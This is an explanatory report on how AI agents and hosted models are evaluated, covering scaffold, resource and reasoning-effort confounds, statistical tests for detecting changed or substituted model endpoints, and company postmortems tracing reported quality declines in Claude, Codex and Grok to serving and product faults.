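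Bulut also tested whether these estimates could predict new combinations. For 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared elsewhere but never together, the predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 points when using the average of the same model's other runs. Knowing only the model is therefore enough to roughly predict an agent's score, but errors of 7 points are too large to rank models with similar scores.

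### When a small share can change a ranking

Bulut's results seem to conflict with the other evidence, mainly because the share of variance due to scaffolds depends on which models are compared. Scaffolds account for 14% of the variance in one study, yet they changed Opus's score by up to 28 points in another.

The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their scores range from 0.4% to 79%. With models that differ so much, almost anything else looks small. In the overlapping runs, the variances were 5.11 for models, 0.85 for scaffolds and 0.31 for pairings. Suppose a company compares only the latest models, with a variance of 0.25, in the same scaffolds. The shares would then be:

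- models: 0.25 / 1.41, or 18%
- scaffolds: 0.85 / 1.41, or 60%
- pairings: 0.31 / 1.41, or 22%

The scaffolds have not changed. Even in the original data, their effect was large in absolute terms. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average (√0.85, or 0.92 on the ability scale) raises the chance of solving a task from 50% to 72%.

The same variances give a rough estimate of how often the weaker of two models would score higher. The calculation assumes normal distributions, scaffolds chosen at random and enough tasks to remove other noise:

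| True gap in ability | Both models in one scaffold | Models in different scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (a 50% chance becomes 57%) | 35% | 42% |
| 3 (a 50% chance becomes 95%) | below 0.1% | 2% |

The better model almost always scores higher if the gap in ability is large, but if the gap is small, comparing the models in different scaffolds is not much better than tossing a coin. Using one scaffold removes the scaffold effect that is common to all models, but not the effect of particular pairings of model and scaffold. The 35% is probably somewhat too high, because part of the pairing variance is random variation that repeated runs would average out.

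Hardy and colleagues found that leaderboards rank complete systems much more reliably than models. They also estimated inter-scaffold reliability, which is how similarly two randomly chosen scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. With many tasks, it approaches the maximum reliability of a model ranking based on one scaffold, which is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between model-scaffold pairings. This is 5.11 / 5.42, or 0.94, with Bulut's figures and 0.25 / 0.56, or 0.45, for the company's closely matched models.

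Across nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are rough, and the interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from near 0 to 0.58.

One study found that scaffolds can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. Results on particular tasks probably varied more between scaffolds than between models (84% probability). Someone who needs particular tasks done may therefore get different results from two scaffolds with equal average scores.

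In Gringras's results, scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variance in safety scores. This figure isn't comparable with Bulut's 14%, because it is a share of all the variation between individual answers, most of which no factor in the study explained. The choice of model explained only 1.5% by the same measure. The scaffold figure also describes average effects, so opposite changes, such as those in Opus and Llama 4, largely cancel out.

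### Memory limits and crashed tests

Coding agents install software and run programs during a test, so their scores also depend on the computer they use. Each task usually runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The evaluator can set the amount of resources a container is guaranteed and a hard limit at which the system shuts it down.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described what happens when the two amounts are the same. The company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic's system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, while the official leaderboard's system allowed short peaks.

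Anthropic then ran one Claude model in six configurations, from this strict limit to no limit at all, with the same scaffold and tasks. The main results were:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to about three times the specification, extra resources mainly prevented crashes, which barely affected the score because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents solving tasks in ways that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests, so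 the extra resources had made the test itself easier.

In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that use little memory, and a generous one helps those that rely on large packages. Either test is reasonable, but they can rank the same two models differently.

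The threshold of three times the specification is an estimate for one benchmark. The p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the score was constant below it, and Anthropic saw a spread of just under 2 points across moderate limits. The effect went in the same direction in other Claude models but varied in size. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and giving agents five times as much memory on that benchmark raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because its service responds more slowly when it is busy, but did not measure this.

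Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Uncertainty from differences in setup adds to prediction noise and data noise, and adding tasks does not reduce it.

In response, Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method in version 4.0 to reset the time, processing power and memory for each task, and gave agents eight hours for every task. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the output token limit.

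The developers also changed how they number versions, which helps with comparisons over time. The first number now changes when tasks or resources change, and evaluators then have to run the agents again. The second number changes when grading changes, and evaluators then only need to rescore saved results. Version 4.0 also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, so a change in a model's score between 3.0 and 4.0 is weak evidence about the model.

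Generous limits remove one confound, but under them an agent that finishes in ten minutes can get the same score as one that takes seven hours. Reporting time and cost alongside the score shows this difference, which users may care about.

### Reasoning effort as a confound

Many models offer effort levels such as "low", "medium" and "high", but these names have no common meaning across companies. Suppose two models perform as follows:

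| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58% | 62% |
| 80,000 | 70% | 66% |

If "medium" means about 20,000 tokens for A and 80,000 for B, B leads by 8 points at medium effort. But B leads by only 4 points when both models use 20,000 tokens, and A leads by 4 when both use 80,000. Testing at a single effort level can't show that the ranking depends on the number of tokens, so an evaluator who can afford it should test each model at several levels and plot its score against tokens or cost. Cost is often the better scale for a buyer because companies charge different prices and divide text into tokens differently.

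Effort can also change between versions of one model, and a provider can change the default level without changing the model, as Anthropic did in its coding tool Claude Code. Hardy and colleagues avoid mixing levels by treating each one as a separate model, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort have separate entries.

A model that uses many tokens can reach limits that would be generous for other models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and sometimes reached the limit on time or output. The developers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so part of Sonnet 5's lost score may reflect the limit rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Gringras had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the safety study, 519 of the 625 empty answers had reached the output limit.

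The effect of more reasoning depends on the test. On 200 multiple-choice questions, Gringras found that prompting five models to reason step by step changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Reasoning can also hide a difference in the weights, as it did in Kaplan's fine-tuned models, so switching it off for both models is sometimes a useful extra check.

### A procedure for comparing agents

1. **Decide what the claim is about.** For a claim about complete systems, run each one in the scaffold and with the limits that will apply in practice.
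2. **For a claim about models, use several scaffolds.** Run every model in each scaffold with the same tools. Include at least one scaffold that neither model's developer built. An evaluator who can afford only one should use a common reference scaffold and limit the claim to it.
3. **Match effort and resources.** Match tokens or cost rather than the names of effort levels. Give every model the same time limit, guaranteed resources and hard limit, and alternate the models' runs so that busy periods affect them equally.
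4. **Check the limits before the main test.** Run one model at the guaranteed resources and again at the hard limit. If the scores differ by more than the evaluator is willing to ignore, lower the hard limit or report results for both.
5. **Classify every failure.** Separate wrong answers from refusals, exhausted time or tokens, memory shutdowns and faults in the service or testing software.
6. **Report each pairing.** Publish the score of every model in every scaffold before any average.

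Some failures are hard to classify. A fault in the provider's service shows nothing about the model's ability, but running out of memory may result from the model's choice to install a large package. Both affect a company that will use the service. The evaluator can report one score that counts faults as failures and another that excludes them, as Starace did. If the two scores rank the models differently, the test hasn't established which model is better.

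Rules for repeating failed attempts must also be the same for every model. Starace's software repeated attempts that ended in a fault but never those that ended in a wrong answer, because repeating wrong answers would have raised the scores unfairly. The account used for the Claude models then ran out of credit, so some of their attempts that ended in a fault were not repeated, while those of Gemini and GPT-5.5 were.

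If the claim is about agents' ability in general, adding benchmarks may help more than adding tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Evaluators would still need several scaffolds, because a model that happens to suit one scaffold can keep that advantage across benchmarks.

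## Hosted models that differ or change under one name

Evaluators often pay a company to run the models they compare, and send requests to its endpoint. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can sell access to that model under the same name, each with its own hardware, software and settings. A company can also change its setup from one month to the next and keep the name.

### How one name can cover different behaviour

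Providers of the "same" model may differ in several ways:

- They store the weights at lower precision, for example 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16.
- They use a different chat template, the pattern of special markers that software puts around each message before the model reads it.
- They cut answers off at a lower output limit than they advertise.
- They mishandle a setting, such as reasoning effort.
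- They add hidden instructions to the system prompt.
- They send requests to different weights.

Small faults in serving software can have large effects. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran open models at temperature zero in several serving programs, keeping the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Ollama added an extra token to the start of every prompt and, by default, penalised repeated tokens, which often occur in step-by-step calculations. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7.

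Rounding differences had smaller effects, and in no consistent direction. Switching off a cache in Ollama raised the same model's score on GPQA Diamond by 3.5 points (seven of 198 questions), while doing so in another program lowered it by one question. Pape and colleagues ran everything themselves, one request at a time, so their figures exclude any effects a commercial provider might add.

Hidden instructions and replaced weights also occur in practice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025, because of rogue employees or faulty updates. In January 2026, the provider Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. Together AI recorded the change in its public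 changelog, but users who didn't read it would have seen only the old name.

Such differences can distort comparisons between models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare chatbots and vote. The site at first ran its open models without a system prompt, while commercial models typically came with one, so the early votes may have been unfair to the open models. The site also warns that some of its providers may serve compressed models without saying so.

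### Epoch AI's comparison of providers

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and kept everything else constant. The models were gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged each score over four runs, retried failed requests up to three times, and counted those that still failed as wrong answers.

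Scores differed between providers for every model, though by more for some models than for others. Epoch AI found several kinds of error:

- Some providers rejected requests because of limits on traffic, which substantially lowered their scores.
- Some returned empty or incomplete answers well before the output limit.
- Some had a lower output limit than they advertised. Epoch AI excluded providers whose limits were too low for the test, since gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond.
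- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. As a result, gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

Failed requests counted as wrong answers, so the gaps reflect both unreliable service and worse answers. Providers also served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI attributes this to early bugs that providers fix over time, so a comparison made soon after a release may underrate the new model.

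*Token Arena* (2026) reports that scores across 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so part of the 9.5 points may be noise.

Epoch AI had a similar problem when it tested gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different combinations of prompt and temperature. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. One such score from a provider would be good evidence of a fault only if it fell well below this range.

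### Testing whether P equals Q

A benchmark is an inefficient way to detect a change because it reduces each answer to right or wrong. Two endpoints can have equal accuracy and still produce very different text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that, on the chosen prompts, the distribution of answers from a reference, P, equals the distribution from the endpoint under test, Q.

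The reference P determines what the test can show. If P comes from published weights that the evaluator runs, the test checks whether a provider serves those weights faithfully. If P comes from the same endpoint a month earlier, the test checks whether the endpoint has changed since then, but not whether it served the published weights faithfully to begin with.

Their test has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments, each of 25 prompts asked the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia.
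2. Sample about ten answers per prompt from each source at temperature 1, with a limit of 50 tokens.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token.
4. Calculate whether answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources.
5. Find out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

The fourth step uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

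MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 34%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 29%. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. If P and Q were the same, all three averages would tend to be equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

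For the fifth step, the evaluator can use a permutation test. This pools the answers to each prompt, then repeatedly divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of these random divisions that give an MMD at least as large as the observed one.

Counting matching positions is a crude measure, but it works with small samples. A test that looked only for identical answers would find almost none among ten long ones. In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.)

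The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024. All of them served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Each test cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. The false-alarm rate was at most 1% per endpoint, so chance is unlikely to explain that many failures.

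Perplexity's endpoints failed every test run on them. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. But its answers seemed less varied than the reference answers, which a changed decoding setting could cause without any change to the weights. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider knew of the study before publication.

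### Log-probability tracking

Checking an endpoint every hour in this way would cost over a hundred dollars a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test for endpoints that return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Log-probabilities show how likely each of the top candidates was, rather than only which token the software drew.

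The evaluator sends the one-letter prompt "x", requests one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. Even at an unchanged endpoint they fluctuate slightly, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature zero. The evaluator therefore repeats the request, averages each token's log-probability over one period, and compares the result with the averages from another period:

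S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 in the first period and −0.55, −1.50 and −2.33 in the second. Then S = (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.03)/3 = 0.06. A permutation test shows whether 0.06 is larger than the usual fluctuation.

A single-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model alter all of its weights a little, which affects its answer to almost any prompt. The researchers compared prompts of different lengths and found that the longest was only about 1% better than "x".

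The sensitivity test used 58 altered copies of each of five small open models, made by fine-tuning, adding random noise or pruning (setting some weights to zero). Each method's score was its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher value to an altered copy than to an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92, a short algebra test 0.88 and Model Equality Testing 0.67. The uncertainty intervals for the first two overlap, so the advantage of tracking over the algebra test is clearer in cost and in detecting very small changes, such as a single step of fine-tuning on one example. All the methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. In one model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

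### A survey of 189 endpoints

The researchers used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This strict rule would miss most of the small changes the method can detect.

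Endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year, but the rate varied widely between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, while the other seven providers had 34 in about 31. Open weights therefore don't guarantee a stable service, because a provider can still change how it runs them.

None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. At an endpoint run by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

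### When an endpoint hides log-probabilities

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities when researchers requested them. In February 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method that works without log-probabilities and needs only the first token of an ordinary answer.

The method relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the output. At temperature zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, and a small change in the model has no visible effect. With a border input, tiny rounding differences make the first token vary between requests. Even a slight change in the weights can break the tie, so that one token appears every time.

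The evaluator first sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer, called border inputs. The evaluator then samples several of these 50 times each as a reference. At each later check, the evaluator samples the same inputs again and compares the results with the reference.

The researchers used five border inputs and sampled each three times. Three samples of one input would not be enough, because if two tokens are evenly tied and nothing has changed, all three samples will match a quarter of the time, as three coin tosses do. The chance that this happens for all five inputs is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

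The table compares the methods. Costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | What the endpoint must return | Cost | Smallest change detected well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short algebra test | Text | $332 | Pruning 1/16 of the weights |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | Pruning half of the weights |
| Border inputs | First token | $2.20 | One fine-tuning step |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | One fine-tuning step, or pruning 1/1,024 of the weights |

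The figures come from the developers of the two cheaper methods, who tested models of at most 9 billion parameters. Costs also depend on how each method is set up. For example, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero was nearly as accurate as border inputs and cost $67.

The researchers found at least one border input at 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model. That finding matches a public record, which is useful confirmation because the earlier survey had no such record to check its results against.

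### What an alarm can and cannot show

An alarm shows that the output distribution changed, but the cause could be new weights, lower precision, a different chat template, a system prompt or new hardware. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a test based on MMD flagged one provider's Mistral endpoint in every trial because the provider left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of trials, which they did not count as a significant difference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also found that changed settings could trigger its test even when the model was the same.

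Comparing an endpoint with a range of legitimate setups instead of a single reference can reduce such alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this for temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts, all of which honest providers change. However, a wider range of acceptable behaviour can also hide a real substitution.

An alarm also doesn't show whether users would notice the change. One fine-tuning step is detectable, but it may not affect any answer that matters. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints and models on programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. An evaluator still has to compare answers on the relevant tasks to find out whether a change matters. One benchmark is not enough, because a compressed model can match the original on one benchmark and differ on others, as Verma notes.

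A model may also have changed even when a test detects no difference. Zhu and colleagues compared three tests on compressed copies of small models, and none could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Tests that check only the first token can miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as the lowered output limits that Epoch AI found.

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts 10% at random, there is a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that all 15 requests in a border-input check reach the original. A dishonest provider could also recognise a test prompt like "x" and handle it differently. The test by Zhu and colleagues is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary user questions and sends each one only once, but it requires a trusted local copy of the model, so it works only for models with open weights.

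### False alarms under repeated testing

Frequent checks produce many false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a test run every hour would raise about 438 false alarms in a year's 8,760 runs, even on a single endpoint that never changed.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006. A permutation test on small samples can't produce a p-value that low. Twenty observations can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and swapping the two groups leaves S the same, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. With samples of ten, an evaluator using this correction would never get an alarm, however large the change. The correction also requires deciding in advance how many tests to run, which is awkward for monitoring with no planned end.

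A better approach is to use a test that remains valid however often someone looks at the results. *Who Drifted* uses one to monitor AI judges, and it works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each new observation, stakes part of the money on there having been a change. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α:

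P(money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the evaluator raises an alarm when the initial dollar has grown to $20. The guarantee covers the whole monitoring period, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for how many times they check.

When the judge never changed, the betting test raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs, compared with 75% for an ordinary test repeated at every new observation. In 16 of 60 runs where the judge did change, the ordinary test raised the alarm before the change.

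Reducing false alarms usually slows detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as choosing an alarm threshold that balances the two. In *Who Drifted*, the betting test typically took about 500 items to detect a subtle change of judge. The survey of endpoints also tried to prevent false alarms, with a threshold of 12 standard deviations. The researchers chose that threshold by judgement and had no confirmed changes to test it on, so it is unknown how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

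## Tracing a reported decline to its cause

An alarm from an endpoint monitor has a date, but most investigations of a decline start with complaints from people who used different prompts, products and settings, and who seldom saved what they sent. Anthropic has published two accounts of how it traced complaints about Claude to their causes. In both cases something other than the weights had changed, and many users were right that their answers had got worse.

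### Three serving faults in 2025

Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the model.

The longest-running fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in). On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

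A second fault began on August 25. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error.

The remaining fault made the software miss likely next tokens. To save time, it searched for them with an approximate method. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. Whether the bug appeared then depended on the batch size, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

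Anthropic's first diagnosis was incomplete. In an early notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic blamed a faulty rollout that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, ending on August 28. The dates and models suggest that this was the token corruption. The misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests peaked three days later, so finding one real fault is not a reason to stop looking for others.

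### Why the reports contradicted each other

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Suppose 100 people send 50 messages each, and 16% of all messages go to the wrong servers and get bad answers. If each message were routed independently, each person would get about eight bad answers. If all of a person's messages went to the same server, about 16 people would get 50 bad answers each and the rest would get none. Anthropic's routing fell between these extremes, so some users repeatedly got bad answers while others, asking similar questions, saw nothing wrong.

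The effects also differed by platform. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The token corruption affected neither service.

### How a diluted fault escapes a test

Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If the fault cut accuracy on affected requests from 80% to 40%, average accuracy would fall by 40 points times the share of requests affected. That is about 0.3 points if 0.8% of requests were affected and 6.4 points if 16% were.

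An evaluator might compare 500 questions from before the fault with an independent run of 500 from after it. The standard error of the gap is

√(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. At the usual 5% significance level, this gives:

| Requests affected | Fall in average | Fall in standard errors | Chance of detection | Questions per run for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.3 points | 0.1 | about 5% | about 250,000 |
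| 16% | 6.4 points | 2.5 | about 70% | about 700 |

At 0.8%, the test would raise an alarm hardly more often than if nothing had changed. Asking the same questions both times helps, but detection would still take about 70,000 questions, assuming the variance from the earlier paired example. The 16% figure also makes detection look easier than it would be, because it held for only one hour.

Splitting the results by server makes the fault far easier to find. If the evaluator knew which servers had handled each request, 12 misrouted requests would usually be enough to detect it. A model with 80% accuracy gets six or fewer of 12 questions right only 2% of the time, while a model with 40% accuracy does so 84% of the time. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about 1,500 requests would include 12 misrouted ones. Checking 20 different splits, with a correction for multiple comparisons, would roughly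 double the number of requests needed.

Sticky routing makes an unsplit test even weaker. If all 500 questions go through one session, they may all reach the same server and provide little more than one observation of the routing. A test run on separate servers can't detect misrouting, however long it is. Anthropic therefore decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It also noted that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault can annoy users without changing whether a task passes or fails.

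### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second investigation followed complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
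| Instruction to be brief | April 16 – 20 | Users of the new system prompt |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much less delay, and it judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, but this change was deliberate, and it looked like a worse model to people who hadn't noticed the new setting.

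The deletion bug came from an attempt to reduce computation. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every request, including the reasons for its previous edits. When a user returned to a session after an hour, the program was supposed to drop old reasoning once, but it dropped everything except the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less of its earlier reasoning to work from, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the service from reusing stored work from earlier requests. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, so one bug probably caused two kinds of complaint that seemed unrelated.

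The brevity instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more.

According to Anthropic, none of this affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude. Someone who sent a fixed set of questions to the API each day, or used the change detectors described earlier, would have correctly found no change in the model but missed the changes in the product.

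### Why internal tests missed the problems

Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. One was a test of how the server queued messages, which ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had also passed code reviews and automated tests, and engineers took more than a week to find it.

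Tests that start with a fresh session could not trigger the bug either. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but they are common for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones, so the bug would have affected a user like him almost constantly.

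Anthropic tested the brevity instruction for several weeks and saw no drop in any of the evaluations it ran. It then shipped the instruction on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. For anyone who compared Claude Code on April 15 and April 17, both the model and the system prompt could have changed, and it would have been easy to blame the model.

Anthropic found the effect through ablation, removing lines of the system prompt to see what each one did. It used a broader set of evaluations than before, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because the older model's score also fell, the drop could be attributed to the instruction rather than to the launch of Opus 4.7.

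The evidence for the 3% drop is weaker than the evidence for the deletion bug. Anthropic gives no error bar or number of questions, and someone who tests many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. Seeing the drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but a second run on new questions would be better evidence. The original tests may have been too small to detect the drop, since even a 500-question test can easily miss one of about that size.

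xAI used ablation on a much larger effect in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had posted offensive messages on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a code change had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that its experiments had identified three responsible lines, including one that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct.

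### OpenAI's search through Codex

OpenAI was less successful at finding a single cause. Complaints about its coding agent, Codex, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a search that found several small problems and no large one.

The team first reduced the number of things that could differ between requests. It moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on for some requests and off for others. It also improved the feedback command so engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that ran it. The team then tested each type of hardware, successive releases of Codex, and two months of changes to the prompt.

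Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in how the software restricted token choice made answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The changes to the prompt did no measurable harm.

Changes in how people used Codex may also have contributed. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues, a step called compaction. Performance fell with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used it. Suppose Codex solves 80% of tasks without compaction and 60% with it. If the share of tasks with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, the average falls from 78% to 74%, even though Codex does as well as before on both kinds of task. Users had also connected more external tools, and Codex did better with simpler setups in OpenAI's tests.

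The search missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes how Codex, starting with a release on October 1, 2025, deleted certain settings before running a user's programs. Some programs need those settings to find fast numerical libraries. Without the settings, these programs still worked but used slower methods, and one test calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Fitch, an outside user, showed the cause by printing the settings inside and outside Codex. He reported it on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day.

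The deletion happened before Codex started keeping logs, and only in the released version. OpenAI's tests of successive releases covered the period when the fault appeared, but they could have revealed it only on a computer set up like the affected users' computers.

### A procedure for tracing a decline

These cases suggest the following order of work:

1. Collect examples that someone else can reproduce, with the whole conversation, the settings, the product's build number and the time.
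2. Replay each example several times on pinned versions from before and after the reported decline.
3. Split the results by product, platform, build and date.
4. Revert the suspected changes one at a time, then together.
5. Confirm that the fix restores the earlier result, on the original examples and on new ones.

In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one reply asks users to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send the session's identifier with examples. A new chat removes leftovers from earlier work, but it would also have hidden Claude Code's deletion bug. An investigator should keep the original session too, and replay both.

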